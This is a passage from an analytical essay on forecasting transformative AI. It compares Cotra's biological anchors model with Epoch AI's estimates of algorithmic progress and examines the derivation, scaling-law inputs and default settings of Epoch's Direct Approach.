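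One comparison in Ho's essay starts with GPT-3 in 2020, Cotra's reference year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho converts the difference into a gain of 2x to 5x a year. This estimate relies on a single test, which developers may have trained for, but even the low end means a halving time of a year, at least twice as fast as Cotra assumed. Cotra's argument that narrow benchmarks exaggerate progress still has some merit, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* allows for the same problem. Ho thinks the effect is modest because some of the models' gains carry over to other tasks.

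### The effect on the date

To see how much these rates matter, suppose effective compute starts at 1e26 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of early 2025, and has to reach 3e34, Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor. The table gives the number of years this takes, first with no limits and then with Cotra's limit of a 1,000-fold total gain from algorithms.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Years, no limit | Years, gain limited to 1,000x |
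|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (Cotra, after 2025) | 1.3x (Cotra) | 22 | 22 |
| 1.9x | 2.7x (8.4-month halving) | 12 | 20 |
| 3.6x | 1.3x | 13 | 13 |
| 3.6x | 3.0x | 8 | 10 |

The last row uses the growth rates that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch's data, which multiply to about 10.7x a year. All four rows exclude the algorithmic gains made between 2020 and 2025. Counting those gains at the 8.4-month rate would shorten the second row's 12 years by about three.

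Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress in language models brings the forecast date forward by a decade if nothing limits the gain. Under Cotra's 1,000-fold limit, it brings the date forward by less than two years, because algorithms reach the limit in seven years and the rest of the gain has to come from physical compute. The limit therefore affects the date more than the halving time does, and it now looks doubtful. At 2.7x a year, the gain since 2020 reaches 1,000x in 2027, and at 6x a year it passed 1,000x around 2024.

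Faster growth in physical compute alone brings the forecast date forward about as much as faster algorithms do. This conflicts with Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that algorithmic progress was the main thing Cotra got wrong, and that correcting it alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. Her growth rate for compute after 2025 matters at least as much, though it is too early to say how far off that rate is.

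### Reruns of the forecast

The best-known recalculation uses Davidson's extension of Cotra's biological anchors model. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model. In his *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, effective compute grows about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original, and the forecast moves to 2030.

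Crox's result does not isolate the effect of Epoch's data. He also added estimates of how much AI research current systems can automate, and the feedback loop, which Cotra's model lacks, amplifies any increase in the inputs.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Epoch's language paper came out two years later, so it cannot have been among her reasons. In his 2026 essay, Ho agrees that she had underestimated software progress and guesses that her current estimate is in the 2030s.

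A sceptic could object that a model with this many adjustable inputs can produce whatever date is popular. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective invites this suspicion by remarking that Crox's 2030 date "matches the current vibes". Its critics go further and argue that an estimate is worthless if even one input has no connection to reality, however carefully the others are averaged. They also cite reasoning models as an unforeseen change that a compute trend cannot capture. Astral Codex Ten considers that change too small to explain why the original forecast was so late.

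The objection is partly fair for the algorithmic input, where credible estimates range from 1.6x to 10x a year. But Epoch published the language estimate before Crox used it, and Hobbhahn had predicted faster algorithmic progress in 2022, so neither chose a rate to reach 2030. Fast growth also makes the date less sensitive to the most speculative input, the compute requirement. Raising the requirement from 3e34 to 1e38 FLOP, Cotra's median for the long-horizon anchor, adds nine years at her growth rates. At 10.7x a year, it adds about three and a half years, if that growth lasts long enough.

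## The Direct Approach as a replacement for the anchors

Epoch AI had no trend to measure for the compute requirement, so it proposed a new method, which it calls the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set it out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They thought Cotra's model had too many free variables and pointed out that its six anchors combine into a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra's model also predicts only the compute needed for human-level AI, with no intermediate milestones, so nobody can test it on existing systems.

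The Direct Approach uses autoregressive models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It estimates how closely such a model would have to imitate human experts for other experts to be unable to tell the difference, then uses a scaling law to calculate how much compute that would take.

### From imitation to compute

The argument starts from Turing's imitation game. If an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from another expert's, the model must be at least as competent, because any shortcoming would give it away. Barnett and Besiroglu measure this by k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge must read to tell the two apart reliably. In chess, where the unit is a move, a program with a k-performance of 250 against a grandmaster judge would probably play at about grandmaster level, because most games end well before 250 moves.

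For TAI, Epoch chose the task of writing scientific papers, reasoning that automating science would transform the economy. But a paper reports work done outside the text, so a model could write one with invented results. An ideal judge who knew exactly how likely the model and human scientists were to produce each text could in principle detect this. Human readers often could not, so fooling them is weaker evidence of competence than fooling the ideal judge.

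The next step links k-performance to the training loss. Part of a model's loss is the unpredictability of human text, which no model can remove. The rest is the gap between the loss and this floor, and it equals the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. In natural-log units, called nats, that takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge ends up on the right side 90% of the time and on the wrong side 10% of the time, so the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. A human judge needs more text than an ideal one, by a multiple called the slowdown factor:

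*k = slowdown factor × 1.76 / (loss − floor)*

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who reviewed a draft for Epoch, objected in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) that judges could notice their own slowness and correct for it, and that people also misread evidence as pointing the wrong way. Arithmetic supports the first objection. A judge with a slowdown factor of 53 who reports 90% confidence has seen enough evidence to give an ideal judge odds of more than 1e50 to 1. Such a judge would almost never be wrong, and would soon learn to stop earlier. Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who notices only one clue in 53 but weighs it correctly, which gives the same k-performance and avoids this problem.

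Sempere also worried about models that are nearly perfect but have rare, obvious tells, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. One such tell takes the judge far past the 90% threshold at once, but the formula assumes the judge stops almost exactly at it. The derivation also treats language as a process whose statistics stay constant and show up in any long enough sample. Sempere found this generally reasonable, but wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new discoveries.

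Another gap is that the loss measures evidence in human text, while k-performance counts tokens of the model's own text, and the two can differ widely. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on human text is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

To turn the gap into compute, Barnett and Besiroglu used the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted to more than 400 language models at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

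*L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

*N* and *D* are again parameters and training data, with data counted in tokens, and 1.69 is the floor on the loss. For any loss above that floor, one combination of *N* and *D* reaches it with the least compute. Sempere noted that a formula with this many adjustable constants can fit almost anything, but thought the larger uncertainty was whether the law would continue to hold. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to general internet text, and scientific writing may follow a different one.

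The result is an upper bound, because a model can be competent without passing for human. A Go program, for example, can play well without playing like a person. Developers may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers. But the bound fails if the scaling law breaks down or if writing convincing papers turns out not to require scientific ability. Sempere called the approach elegant and recommended publication, but wanted the paper to make clearer that it produces a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

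### Whether loss tracks capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

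Models with almost the same loss can score very differently on benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses are all between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

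Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. The Direct Approach depends only on that minimum, since its claim is that a model with a low enough loss must be competent. If reinforcement learning makes models competent at a higher loss, the approach overestimates the compute that TAI requires, which is consistent with treating its estimate as an upper bound. However, all of these models are far from passing for experts over a whole paper, so they provide little evidence about what happens as loss approaches its floor.

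Ivanov estimated how much progress in capability does not show up as lower loss. Across 19 reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the same index. That is 52% of the rate at which the best such models improved, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

Loss has also started to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. (Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, is now at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.) Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on that code, so the figures do not show how much further the loss can fall.

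The claim that the Direct Approach makes testable predictions about milestones is harder to defend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, which was that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. K-performance predicts how long a model can pass for human, which an experiment could test, but it does not predict what the model will be able to do by then.

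### A worked example

Epoch based the length of a typical paper on a survey of 120 million publications, which averaged 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that is 5,600 tokens. For the slowdown factor, take 53, the median of Epoch's estimates. The loss must then come within

*53 × 1.76 / 5,600 = 0.017 nats per token*

of the floor. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law, had a gap of about 0.25 nats, fifteen times as large. By their law, the cheapest way to reach 0.017 is a model with 8e13 parameters and 4e16 training tokens, about 30,000 times as much text as Chinchilla's. Training it would take 2e31 FLOP, close to Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor.

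In 2024, Epoch researchers found a problem with the law itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit was

*L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366*

With this version, the same example takes 2e29 FLOP, about 120 times less. The two fits' estimates of the floor also differ by 0.13 nats, nearly eight times the 0.017-nat gap that the example requires. Even a developer who measured a model's loss exactly could not tell whether it was that close to the floor.

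The result depends heavily on the number of tokens and on the slowdown factor:

| Tokens before a judge can tell | Slowdown factor | FLOP, original law | FLOP, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 53 | 6e24 | 4e23 |
| 5,600 | 53 | 2e31 | 2e29 |
| 56,000 | 53 | 7e37 | 7e34 |
| 5,600 | 9.8 | 1e36 | 2e33 |
| 5,600 | 290 | 3e26 | 1e25 |

Under the original law, fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. A tenfold smaller gap requires 10^(1/0.34) times as many parameters and 10^(1/0.28) times as much data, and the exponents add up to 6.5. With the refit, they add up to 5.6. In Cotra's model, a tenfold longer horizon adds only one order of magnitude. The Direct Approach therefore needs a much more precise estimate of how long a task TAI must manage.

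The formula also shows how loose the upper bound may be. With the methods of 2022, a training run of 1e26 FLOP would give a k-performance of about 850 tokens. A thousandfold gain from better algorithms would raise that only to about 2,500, less than half the length of an average paper. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

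### How wide the new distribution is

Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff to estimate both quantities and averaged the estimates into a distribution for each. For k-performance, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens, and the median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of an average paper. For the slowdown factor, the middle 70% runs from about 10 to 289.

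Treating the two as independent and applying the original Chinchilla law gives a median requirement of about 1e35 FLOP. The 80% interval runs from 1e26 to 1e44, or 18 orders of magnitude, and the 90% interval spans 23. The published chart agrees with this calculation. A bell curve this wide has a peak density of about 0.057 per order of magnitude, and the chart's vertical axis ends at 0.06. Its horizontal axis runs from 1e5 to 1e65 FLOP.

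So the Direct Approach does not fix the wide spread that Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's model, and allowing for errors in the scaling law would widen its spread further. Its median of 1e35 is about three times Cotra's medium-horizon median, even though it assumes better algorithms than those of 2020. The refit lowers the Direct Approach median to about 3e32.

One remaining advantage is that experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for judging quickly, and with the right level of confidence, whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with that of an ideal judge would give the slowdown factor. Even if the experiment settled that factor exactly, uncertainty about the required k-performance would leave an 80% interval 13 orders of magnitude wide. To learn more about k-performance,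 they suggested applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing its predictions with the compute it actually took to master each game.

### The interactive forecast

Epoch AI built an online model that combined the requirement with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and let users change the inputs. With the default settings, TAI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch warned that these figures extrapolate trends and do not represent its researchers' overall views.

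The requirement is no lower than Cotra's, so something else must explain the early date. One reason is that Epoch adjusted the requirements because the method gives an upper bound. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This lowers a requirement of 1e32, seven orders above 1e25, to 1e30, and the median of 1e35 to about 1e32. Epoch argued that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but did not derive the fraction 5/7.

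The other reason is that effective compute grows fast. At Epoch's 4e17 FLOP per dollar, a $61 million training run in 2023 buys 2.4e25 FLOP. In Epoch's central estimates, spending then grows about 3x a year, hardware improves about 1.7x a year including gains from specialised chips, and algorithms improve 1.8x a year. Effective compute therefore grows about 9x a year and reaches 1e32 around 2030, close to the published median. Without the 5/7 adjustment, it would need at least three more years, and probably longer, because spending would be nearing its limit.

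Epoch also lowered the probability of requirements that past training runs should already have met. It treated each year without TAI as evidence against requirements near the size of that year's largest runs. This evidence weakened gradually for larger requirements. Removing everything below 1e25 FLOP would have left an odd distribution, in which 1e25 FLOP had no chance of being enough but slightly more had a substantial chance. Only about 7% of the original distribution lay below 1e25 FLOP, so the update changed the median much less than the 5/7 adjustment did.

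For algorithmic progress, Epoch started from its estimate of 2.5x a year for computer vision and discounted it because progress towards TAI might be slower. Epoch used an internal poll to set the discount at about a third on a logarithmic scale, which gives the 1.8x. Epoch later estimated 2.7x a year for language models, which suggests that no discount was needed.

Epoch revised the defaults several times. In July 2023 it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the vision estimate. In October 2023 it raised spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246% by using the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. The new range looks better in hindsight, because Epoch later found that the cost of frontier models had grown 2.4x to 3.5x a year (140% to 250%). In March 2024 Epoch switched off the interactive controls.

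The written specification does not reflect these changes. Its appendix still has the old range for spending growth and, for algorithms, the range from the poll that Epoch dropped in July 2023. The main text gives the scaling constant *A* as 306 instead of 406.4, which would cut the requirement in the worked example by about half. A formula in the appendix also sets the minimum gain from specialised chips at 250-fold, while the text gives that figure as the maximum. The formula probably contains a misprint, because such a large gain is inconsistent with Epoch's own price for 2023 computation.

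The revisions moved the result by several years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* recorded a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050 before the October revision. The tournament superforecasters' figures for algorithmic progress and spending moved the median to 2065, and the experts' figures moved it to 2052. Spending growth made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

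The forecasters expected TAI much later than the model predicted from their inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. When the tournament's organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the survey question was about world output growing by more than 15% in a year, while in the model TAI arrives once someone can afford to train it.
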